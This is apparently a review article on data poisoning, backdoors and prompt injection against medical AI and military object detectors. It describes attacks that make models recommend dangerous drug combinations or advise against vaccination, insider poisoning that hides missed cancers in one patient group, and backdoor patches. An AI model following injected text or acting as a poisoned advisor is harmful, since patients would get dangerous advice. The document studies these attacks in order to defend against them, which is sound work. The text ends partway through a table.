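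On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o averaged 89.6 per cent when it could consult a clean collection of documents and scored 77.9 per cent when the collection was poisoned. It scored 67.4 per cent with no documents, so even the poisoned collection was better than none. On a second set, the attack had little effect, lowering the score from 37.8 to 36.8 per cent.

### The invented eye disease

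Chatbots have also repeated planted medical information outside the laboratory. Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden made up an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented it as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Someone who complained of sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time might have received the diagnosis (Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

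The false information fooled the chatbots even though it was "painfully obvious" nonsense, in the words of Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. It also fooled some people, including three researchers in India who cited the fake papers in an article for the medical journal *Cureus*. The journal later retracted the article, according to Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

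The chatbots could have learned of the disease in training or found the papers through a live web search. Either way, the researchers had chosen an easy target, because bixonimania, unlike a common drug, had no genuine text written about it that could contradict the fake papers.

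## Poisoning and prompt injection tested on medical models

An attacker who can't get false text into a model's pretraining data can still corrupt its fine-tuning or, without changing its training, add a malicious instruction to its prompt. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks on the same medical tasks, using data from the same patients, in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*.

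### Two routes to the same bad advice

The researchers used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from critical care patients at a Boston hospital. They shortened the notes with GPT-4 and kept 200 for testing. They asked the models whether each patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug the patient needed and which tests to order.

The prompt attack added a one-sentence instruction to each request. In the drug task, the instruction was to include ibuprofen and warfarin whatever the patient's condition. Taken together, these drugs can cause serious bleeding. In the vaccine task, the instruction was to explain how the patient's condition might lead to side effects and to advise against vaccination.

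For the poisoning attack, the researchers saved the bad answers that these prompts produced. They then fine-tuned new copies of the models on the other 1,000 notes, pairing each normal request with a bad answer. The table shows how often two of the eight models gave each piece of advice.

| Model and advice | No attack | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
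|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: have the vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: take the dangerous combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: have an MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: have the vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: take the dangerous combination | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: have an MRI scan | 36.0% | 95.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

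Poisoning and prompt injection were about equally effective on most models. The exception was PMC-Llama 13B, a small medical model that was bad at following instructions, including malicious ones. Prompt injection raised its rate of recommending the dangerous combination only from 2.5 to 11.4 per cent, but poisoning raised it to 74.1 per cent.

Both attackers in this study had a lot of control. The prompt attacker built a medical app on another company's model and hid the sentence in the app's instructions. The poisoner controlled the whole fine-tuning process and distributed the finished model. The results therefore provide little evidence about what an outsider could do by changing only a few records.

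The attack grew stronger as the share of poisoned examples rose. The effect levelled off at about 75 per cent for CT scans and X-rays but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. These shares are very large compared with the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, probably because this attack had no trigger and the clean examples contradicted it. Someone who could alter 2 per cent of a hospital's fine-tuning data would probably achieve little with this attack.

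Fine-tuning attacks need far fewer poisoned examples when they use a trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, not specific to medicine, in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a chosen phrase appeared.

### What the exam scores missed

Yang and colleagues also gave clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o three standard medical exams and concluded that the scores were similar, which is mostly right. The poisoned version scored higher in three of the nine comparisons and lower in six. Two of the drops exceed three standard errors, so they look too large to be chance. The version trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9 per cent on one exam, compared with 73.6 per cent for the clean version, and the version trained to recommend the drug combination scored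 61.2 per cent on another, compared with 67.7 per cent.

A hospital that received only the poisoned model, though, would have no clean version to compare it with. A score of 61.2 per cent wouldn't look suspicious, since one of the clean versions scored 61.6 per cent on the same exam.

The advice might not look suspicious either. Without any attack, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8 per cent of patients, fewer than the poisoned GPT-4o did. The poisoned models also gave plausible medical reasons for their bad advice. The paper reports that GPT-4 was less than 1 per cent accurate at telling clean answers from malicious ones. Guessing would get about half right, so the figure is presumably the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 caught.

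Rewording the requests worked better as a defence. On GPT-4o, it lowered the success rate of the prompt attack by about 33 points on average and that of the poisoning attack by about 43, which suggests that the poisoned model had partly learned to react to exact wording. But when the researchers included reworded requests in the poisoned training data, rewording lowered the success rate by only about 10 points, and on Llama-3.3 it made no real difference.

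### Dangerous advice in simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection in conversations between simulated patients and commercial chatbots. It used 12 scenarios of six turns each. At the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, software secretly added text to the patient's message. In the milder scenarios, the text used details of the case to promote a product, and in the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack counted as successful if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

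The researchers ran every scenario on three small models, three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts, or 94.4 per cent. It succeeded every time against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 30 times out of 36 against Claude 3 Haiku. Without the attack, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in four of 108 conversations.

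The headline rate combines scenarios that differ widely in danger. Five of the 12 promoted red ginseng, for example to a patient with diabetes. A far more dangerous one tried to get the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. That attack worked in six of nine attempts. The other three were all on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused each time. The models recommended methotrexate, another drug that harms the fetus, in all nine attempts. In all nine attempts at another scenario, they recommended the opioid meperidine to a patient taking an antidepressant that makes it dangerous.

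(The paper gives a success rate of 91.7 per cent for extremely harmful advice, based on 36 attempts. Its list of scenarios implies 45 attempts and 42 successes, or 93.3 per cent. The figures for "high" and "extremely high" harm seem to have been swapped, which makes little difference.)

At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the bad advice in 75 of the 108 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 14 of 36, less than half as often as either of the others.

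In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide test five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four times. This is a small sample, because an attack that works 60 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about one time in 13.

This last test imitated malicious code in the patient's browser that rewrote the first message. Code with that much access could probably also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen, in which case the model's resistance wouldn't matter. Resistance matters more when attackers can only reach something the model reads, such as a referral letter. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, list less visible places to hide instructions, including invisible characters, images and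 file metadata.

### How well models resist in 2026

Developers' own tests suggest that resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks directly from a user and 3.77 per cent of those hidden in material such as emails and web pages, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

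A low failure rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 30 tries, so some situations must have been much safer than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

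Medical tests have given much worse results. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 per cent. When a model had first answered a question correctly, the false sentence led to a wrong answer 36 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at its higher tested reasoning level. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5, which it says resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

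The content of the attacks probably explains part of the gap. Many of the attacks in developers' tests contain a command, and developers can train a model to ignore commands in a document. A false medical claim has no command to ignore, and a model that reads patient records is meant to treat most of their contents as true.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found evidence for this in *The Model Knows Better*, which tested eight attacks on systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. At least one existing defence worked against each of the two attacks that gave the model an instruction. But even with the best existing defence, a note that claimed expert consensus supported it changed 31 per cent of correct decisions in a system built on Qwen3.8-27B and 44 per cent in one built on Llama-3.3-70B. Discussion among the agents didn't reliably help, because they all read the same false note.

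Zhou and colleagues found that false claims succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time when attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, compared with 18.5 per cent when attributed to the patient. Warning the models that the added text might be false lowered the success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web lowered it much more, from 81.5 to 16.1 per cent on one set of difficult questions.

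The models often have the knowledge to reject the false claim. When Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed an injected note to check the note separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the note in 84 to 89 per cent of cases. They used this to build a defence in which one model separates the findings in a record from the opinions, another checks each opinion against the findings, and the system decides again without the opinions that failed. On one set of exam questions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 22–61 per cent to 4–7 per cent. A false laboratory result would presumably be harder to catch than a false opinion, because the check relies on the findings as evidence.

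Without such a check, a doctor may not realise that anything influenced the answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) found that a bare assertion of the wrong answer misled GPT-5.4 49 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fabricated clinical claim. In a smaller sample, 87 per cent of GPT-5.4's visible answers didn't mention the assertion. When a second model checked an open model's full reasoning for outside influence, it caught 78 per cent of corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. It caught at most 32 per cent when it could read only the visible answers. Commercial developers usually withhold the full reasoning.

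Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how well the leading commercial models of 2026 resist poisoned fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 less resistant than Llama-2. Strong resistance would be surprising, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model imitate its examples.

### Reach, duration and repair

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Patients affected by one attack | How long it lasts | How a hospital might notice | How to repair it |
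|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to training data, or to the model before delivery | Everyone whose case matches the target | Until the hospital replaces the model | Comparison with a clean model; exam scores rarely help | Retrain on clean data or return to an older version |
| Prompt injection | A way to add text that the model reads | Usually one | While the text stays in the model's input | Finding the text; the answer may not mention it | Delete the text and block the way it got in |
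| Evasion | Control of one scan, photograph or message | One | One input | A person checks the original | Repeat with a clean input, though the weakness remains |
| Model stealing | Permission to send many questions | None directly | Permanently, since nobody can recall the copy | An unusual number of questions | Limit questions to prevent further copying |
| Membership inference | The model's answers and details of a particular person | Each person the attacker checks | Permanently, since nobody can take back the disclosure | Very difficult, since the questions can look ordinary | Retrain with privacy protection to prevent further disclosures |

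Model stealing and membership inference don't change anyone's treatment, so the main comparison for patient safety is between prompt injection and poisoning. Prompt injection is easy but usually affects only one conversation, while poisoning is harder to carry out but can affect every user until someone replaces the model.

Poisoning a model can affect far more patients than putting a malicious sentence in one patient's referral letter, which can affect only that patient even if it always works. Suppose a hospital's AI system advises on 200 patients a day, and 1 per cent of them have the condition an attacker is targeting. In 180 days, the system will see 360 such patients. If poisoning succeeds 60 per cent of the time, roughly as it did with GPT-4o and the drug combination, 216 of them will get bad advice.

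A hospital also can't assume that more training will fix a model it suspects was poisoned. Goh and colleagues point to Anthropic research in which backdoors survived standard safety training. They suggest testing models on complicated cases, where faulty reasoning should be easier to see than in exam questions. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and the poisoned models in the two-route study were good at justifying bad advice.

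An attacker can get the same reach without poisoning any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by directly changing 1.1 per cent of its weights, and the model maintained its performance on other medical tasks. Checking the training data would not reveal this tampering.

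### When an injection reaches many patients

The trade-off doesn't hold when many conversations share the text that the attacker changed. In the two-route study, for example, the malicious prompt was in the app's hidden instructions, so it would have reached every user of the app, just as the poisoned model would. The prompt would still have been much easier to remove than the poisoned model, because the developer would only have had to delete a sentence.

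Shared equipment creates a similar problem. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 video clips and considered an attacker who gets between the surgical camera and the AI system. A false label shown throughout a clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. In an operating theatre, such an attack could affect every operation until someone found it.

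Reference documents may be the most important exception, because a system can retrieve the same guideline for every patient with a given condition. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared malicious text in a user's question with malicious text in retrieved documents across 13 open models. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rate of seriously harmful answers was 65.7 per cent when the text was in the question and 7.8 per cent when it was in a document. The comparison is rough, because the questions came from different datasets. The researchers also counted an answer as harmful whenever they couldn't read the automated judge's verdict, which happened 27 per cent of the time.

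Even a success rate of 7.8 per cent matters if the document is widely used. In the invented hospital, one altered guideline would lead to bad advice for about 28 of the 360 patients. The attacker would need access to the guideline but not to any training data, and the false text would stay in use until someone corrected it.

Text in a patient's record usually affects only that patient, but it can last for years. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that clinicians copy earlier notes into new ones, so a mistaken diagnosis can come to look like confirmed history. Deleting the original text would not remove the copies.

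An agent with a stored memory could spread an injection further. If a malicious document causes it to save a false rule about a drug, the agent may apply that rule in later conversations without the document. How many patients this affects depends on who shares the memory. Goh and colleagues recommend separating chatbots' memory by user to protect privacy, which would also limit the spread of a false rule. It would help less if the user were a doctor with hundreds of patients.

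Prompt injection can also lead to poisoning. Yang and colleagues made their poisoned training data by saving the answers that models gave under a prompt attack. A hospital could do the same by accident if it fine-tuned a new model on notes that a compromised assistant had helped to write. Deleting the malicious prompt would not repair the new model.

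## How a hospital's data could be poisoned unnoticed

In the fine-tuning experiments on medical models, the attacker controlled the whole training process. Hardly anyone has that much control over a hospital's AI, but many employees can add to the records it learns from. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue that this access makes medicine unusually exposed to poisoning.

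They make the fullest argument for that view, but they ran no experiments. They selected 41 studies from 2019 to 2025, noted how much poisoned data the attacks needed, and constructed eight scenarios in which someone attacks medical AI in similar ways. They gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks, so one can't tell from the collection how often poisoning fails.

### An attacker with an ordinary job

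In most of the scenarios, the attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician, a pathology worker, a data analyst or a research coordinator. This person can enter false data during normal work and knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but has no access to the model's code, the training computers or the deployed system. The motive might be money, sabotage or hatred of a particular group.

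Such an attacker threatens even practitioners who dismiss poisoning because they collect their own clinical data. Building a model in-house doesn't help either, since the same employees supply its training data.

| What the attacker poisons | Who does it | Estimated time to detection | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiology model | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
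| A language model that advises clinicians | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| An agent that schedules operations | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| A pathology model that several hospitals train together | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Health records, through fake patients | A coordinated group | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
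| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to old crisis records | Over a year | Low |
| A vendor's medical model | A state, a competitor or a vendor's employee | Over a year | Medium |

None of the eight scenarios is rated "high" confidence, which the researchers reserve for those that healthcare-relevant experiments directly support. "Medium" means the support comes from similar studies in other fields.

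### Missed cancers in one group of patients

The paper opens with a hospital network that uses AI to look for early lung cancer. The model retrains regularly on new scans from the hospitals. Over weeks or months, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, or 0.025 per cent. The simplest poisoned images would show tumours in patients from one demographic group but be labelled as healthy.

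The model learns to overlook tumours in that group. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to later scans, because the patients' own characteristics act as the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which AI recognised patients' race from medical images, so the model might not need race to be recorded. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) describes poisoning as especially dangerous partly because the attacker needs access to the training data but not to the deployed system.

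The poisoning barely changes the model's overall accuracy. If doctors notice that the model misses more cancers in one group, they can attribute this to well-known disparities in healthcare. Researchers discover the cause only years later, when they review which patients were diagnosed late.

The number of images needed is the weakest part of this scenario. Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, usually with a success rate of at least 60 per cent. Those figures come from other researchers' laboratory experiments, mostly on ordinary text and pictures. The paper cites the stop-sign study by Gu and colleagues, which involved no medical images, for the claim that 200 to 400 images suffice in a dataset of either 10,000 or a million.

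The best evidence for a fixed number is the gibberish backdoor, whose trigger no clean text contradicted. A hospital's archive, by contrast, does contain correctly labelled cancers from the targeted group. Suppose the group makes up 10 per cent of the million images and 1 per cent of its images show early cancer. That gives 1,000 correct examples. By the same rough calculation as for false statements about a common drug, 250 false examples would make the model miss this share of the group's cancers:

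> 250 / (250 + 1,000) = 20 per cent

With ten times as much genuine data, the poisoned share would fall to about 2.4 per cent. If the group made up only 1 per cent of the images, there would be just 100 correct examples and the poisoned share would rise to 71 per cent. A large dataset therefore probably protects large groups of patients, but those from small groups or with rare diseases would be in more danger.

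Abtahi and colleagues instead attribute the fixed number to repetition. A model typically goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern. But it goes through every genuine image just as often, so repetition doesn't change the proportion of poisoned samples.

Adding the false labels may also be harder than the scenario suggests. A technician can store an image, but the diagnosis usually comes from a radiologist's report, which the technician would have to change or bypass.

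Nobody has measured how long a hospital would take to notice the poisoning. The researchers estimate it from what they call expert judgement. For radiology, they give "years" in the opening story and 6 to 12 months in the table. Elsewhere they give 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems generally, and in the conclusion they say it is often 12 to 24 months or more.

### Hospitals that train a model together

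Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator combines the changes, sends out a new version, and repeats the process many times. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends the method for medicine because the raw patient data never has to leave the hospital.

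This also makes poisoning harder to trace. The coordinator can't look at the records behind a suspicious change, and some systems also hide each hospital's changes from the coordinator. In the scenario by Abtahi and colleagues, one of 20 to 50 hospitals sends manipulated changes until the shared model misclassifies rare cancers at every hospital. To the other hospitals, the fault seems to have come from normal joint training.

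A coordinator can combine the hospitals' changes with a rule that limits any one participant's influence, such as taking the median instead of the average. Suppose four honest hospitals want to change a parameter by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and an attacker sends 5. The average is 1.09, but the median is 0.12, close to the 0.115 it would be without the attacker. An attacker who sends 0.14 moves the median just as far without standing out. Over many rounds and millions of parameters, small pushes like this could add up. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past such rules by keeping their changes within the normal range.

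This scenario is more convincing than the radiology one in that few hospitals have many examples of a rare cancer, so there is less genuine data to contradict the false data. Having few cases also makes testing difficult, since a hospital that sees five a year could easily attribute two errors to chance.

The hospital where the false data originates has the best chance of finding it. In another example from the paper, each of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 samples, and one hospital's share includes 250 poisoned samples. The poisoned samples make up 0.025 per cent of the combined data but 1.25 per cent of that hospital's own, and its staff can look at the records. This only helps if the hospital is honest and a single employee poisoned the data without its knowledge.

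### One vendor, many hospitals

Many hospitals start from a model that a vendor has already trained on medical images or text. In the vendor scenario, an attacker gets 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples into that training. The vendor sells the model to 50 to 200 institutions, and each fine-tunes it on local data. Attackers can design backdoors to survive fine-tuning, so every hospital may inherit the same backdoor.

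Each hospital sees only its own few errors, and its contract may forbid it from inspecting the model closely. The researchers add that a vendor that discovered the problem would have strong legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

They cite the SolarWinds attack as a precedent. Intruders got into a software company and tampered with a product that it then distributed to thousands of organisations. This is good evidence that a determined attacker can get inside a vendor, but weaker evidence that poisoning would stay hidden, because the intruders inserted malicious code that investigators could find and read. A poisoned model might be harder to diagnose because it contains only parameters, not malicious code.

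When many hospitals share one vendor, their complaints can arrive in one place, an advantage the scenario largely leaves out. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, as the FDA notes in its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. Once somebody finds the fault, the vendor can withdraw the model everywhere.

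### Does privacy law get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. In their clearest example, someone recruits 200 to 500 people to pose as patients and make appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months. They describe unusual heart symptoms, play them down as "probably just stress" and include a chosen phrase, for example about the trouble starting after a change of diet. AI scribes, which write up consultations automatically, add all of this to the patients' records.

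The paper doesn't specify what the model would learn from these visits. Presumably the visitors have healthy hearts and normal test results, so a model trained on their records would learn that people who use the phrase aren't ill. Real heart patients who happened to use it would then be at risk of being judged healthy.

The researchers estimate that the plan would cost $100 to $400 a person, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. It requires hundreds of people to keep a secret for over a year, which is one reason to share the researchers' low confidence in it.

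No single visit looks wrong, so somebody would have to compare the records of many patients, perhaps at several institutions, to find the pattern. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The paper describes a vicious circle in which a hospital can't justify the search without evidence of an attack, which it needs the search to find.

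The best reply, also in the paper, is that both laws allow some uses of records for running a health service or for legitimate security purposes. The researchers conclude that the difficulties are "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital has to write down what it will monitor and why, and make sure the monitoring doesn't discriminate against patients. This is tedious, but hospitals already do a lot of compliance work like it.

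Many useful checks don't require comparing patients. To catch an insider, a hospital can record which employee added or changed each training example and look for unusual activity. To catch a poisoned vendor model, hospitals can share totals rather than records. Suppose a sound model misses 5 of every 100 cancers in some group and a poisoned one misses 8. At a single hospital with 100 such cancers, a sound model would miss 8 or more by chance about 13 per cent of the time. If 20 such hospitals using the poisoned model add up their figures, they will find about 160 missed cancers instead of the expected 100, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. They would have to wait until they knew which patients had cancer, and they would still have to find out why the model missed so many.

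Some privacy techniques might even limit poisoning, and the FDA suggests considering one of them, differential privacy, against forged data. It adds random noise during training so that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the limit for a single false record is about 2.7. But the limit for k records is e^(kε), which for 250 records has more than 100 digits and so guarantees nothing. Setting ε to 0.01 would lower the limit for 250 records to about 12, but that much noise would probably make the model less accurate.

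Privacy law probably slows detection, especially where cautious managers read it strictly. The law matters most for the fake-patient attack, which is also one of the least likely scenarios. Hospitals could do a great deal to guard against insiders and vendors without comparing any patients' records.

### No confirmed medical case

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of anyone poisoning an AI system in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that the question is "not if" this will happen "but when", though they state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi says the aim is to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur.

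Reports of faulty devices contain no sign of poisoning either. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 1,460 adverse events reported to the FDA between 2015 and 2024 for devices that use machine learning. About 92 per cent were malfunctions and 7.8 per cent were injuries. The most common specific problems were poor image quality (421 reports) and false negatives (103), and poisoning isn't on the paper's list.

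This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A false negative is exactly what a poisoned cancer detector would produce, and the person filling in the report would have no way of knowing the cause. Few manufacturers may be looking, too. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA and found that for over 65 per cent of the devices, the summary described either no method of security assessment or an inadequate one. (A manufacturer may of course do more than it publishes.)

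Mitra and colleagues worry more about false data that reaches a device while it is in use, which they consider the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. They judged that 11 of the 15 devices they examined were vulnerable to it, often through a connected camera, sensor or glucose meter. The known security problems in medical devices are also more ordinary than poisoning. One recall, which affected over 90,000 insulin-pump users, concerned a possible weakness in the remote control. In 2025, HiddenLayer researchers examining a widely used AI scribe took two hours to find a way to steal passwords and healthcare data, using prompt injection and a flaw in ordinary software.

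### Watching for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system, MEDLEY, that would detect poisoning by running several models on the same cases and comparing their outputs. It would include models from different vendors, models of different designs, and older versions of the same model. Poison in one dataset should affect only some of them, so the poisoned models' outputs would begin to differ from the rest. If the current models' outputs all match but differ from those of the old versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, someone should investigate it.

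Unpoisoned models also disagree, as expert radiologists do in about 3 to 5 per cent of cases. MEDLEY would therefore measure the normal rate of disagreement first, then watch for changes within particular groups of patients. An invented example shows why the groups matter. A hospital runs an old and a new model on 100,000 scans, and they normally disagree on 4 per cent, or 4,000. One group of patients accounts for 10,000 of the scans, with 400 disagreements and 100 cancers. Poisoning causes the new model to miss 60 of those cancers that the old one catches.

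Across the whole hospital, disagreements rise from 4,000 to about 4,060, which is well within normal variation. Within the group, they rise from 400 to about 460, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 checks. But a hospital that monitored 100 groups would see a jump that large by chance every seven or eight rounds of checks, and staff would need time to investigate these false alarms.

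The idea is sensible, but nobody has validated it for this purpose. The researchers acknowledge this and list the cost of running several models, the number of alarms and the burden on clinicians as open questions. Two of them also helped to develop MEDLEY, so they are not neutral. Models from different vendors may share a public dataset or start from the same pretrained model, so they could be poisoned in the same way and give the same wrong answer. Comparing a model with an older version doesn't help if the attack began before the older version was trained.

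The paper also recommends building models whose outputs people can check against known facts. Its example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would stand out. Such a check would do little in the cancer scenario, because "no tumour" is always an anatomically possible result.

### What regulators ask for

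As of late 2026, neither the US nor the EU seems to have a rule in force that specifically requires makers of medical AI to defend against poisoning. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA lists data poisoning as a risk and suggests that manufacturers consider validating and authenticating data, searching for anomalies, checking that nobody has altered files, and using adversarial training. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even the final version will contain only recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

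These suggestions would stop some attacks, but not those by a typical insider. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, can show whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, but not whether an authorised employee entered a false diagnosis in the first place. Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion.

The draft's sections on testing are more useful. They recommend that manufacturers test on data from different sites than the training data, and report results separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity. A model that misses cancers in one group could fail this test if the test set includes enough cancers from that group, but the draft doesn't insist on that unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about the group. The test also takes place before the device goes on sale, so it wouldn't catch poison that enters during later retraining.

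The draft already has some practical effect. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA is asking dramatically more security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet. US law separately requires makers of connected devices to address cybersecurity in general, and the agency issued final guidance on that subject, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in February. In an August discussion paper, it also raised the question of monitoring the outside models that generative AI devices depend on, which is relevant to the vendor scenario. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper set no policy.

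Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Most medical devices that use AI count as high-risk. Industry groups asked for medical devices to follow device law alone, but the amendments agreed in May 2026 kept them under both device law and the AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

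The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, VdA. The requirements could also be narrowed before then. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows limits on several articles, including Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which systems and requirements this covers.

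## Poisoning tests on military object detection

Public experiments on poisoning military AI are much rarer than those on medical AI. The most direct is *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, poisoned models that find military vehicles in photographs. The attack required poisoning a large share of the training data, and it damaged the models so much that a developer would probably have noticed.

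### How to poison an object detector

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. A detection usually counts as correct if the label is right and the predicted box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. A detector can mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there.

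Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around the objects. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) showed in *BadDet* how to plant a backdoor by editing those images and boxes. To make the detector miss people, for example, they put a small chessboard pattern on each person in some of the training images and deleted that person's box. They tested four versions of the attack on two detectors, using two public collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO.

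| What the trigger does | Share of images poisoned | Success | Success after further training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a false object | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Changes the label of the object it is on | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Changes every label in the picture | 30% | 47–76% | 14% |
| Makes the object it is on disappear | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

### The test on military vehicles

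Liezenga and colleagues used the third version, in which one patch changes every label. They found no suitable public dataset, so they built their own, MilCivVeh, from images available online. It has 1,456 images containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors from the widely used YOLO family on this dataset. In the poisoned images, they blended a colourful patch into the top left corner and relabelled every object as a military truck.

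The table gives the range of results over nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Share of images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Success on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75 | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95 | – |
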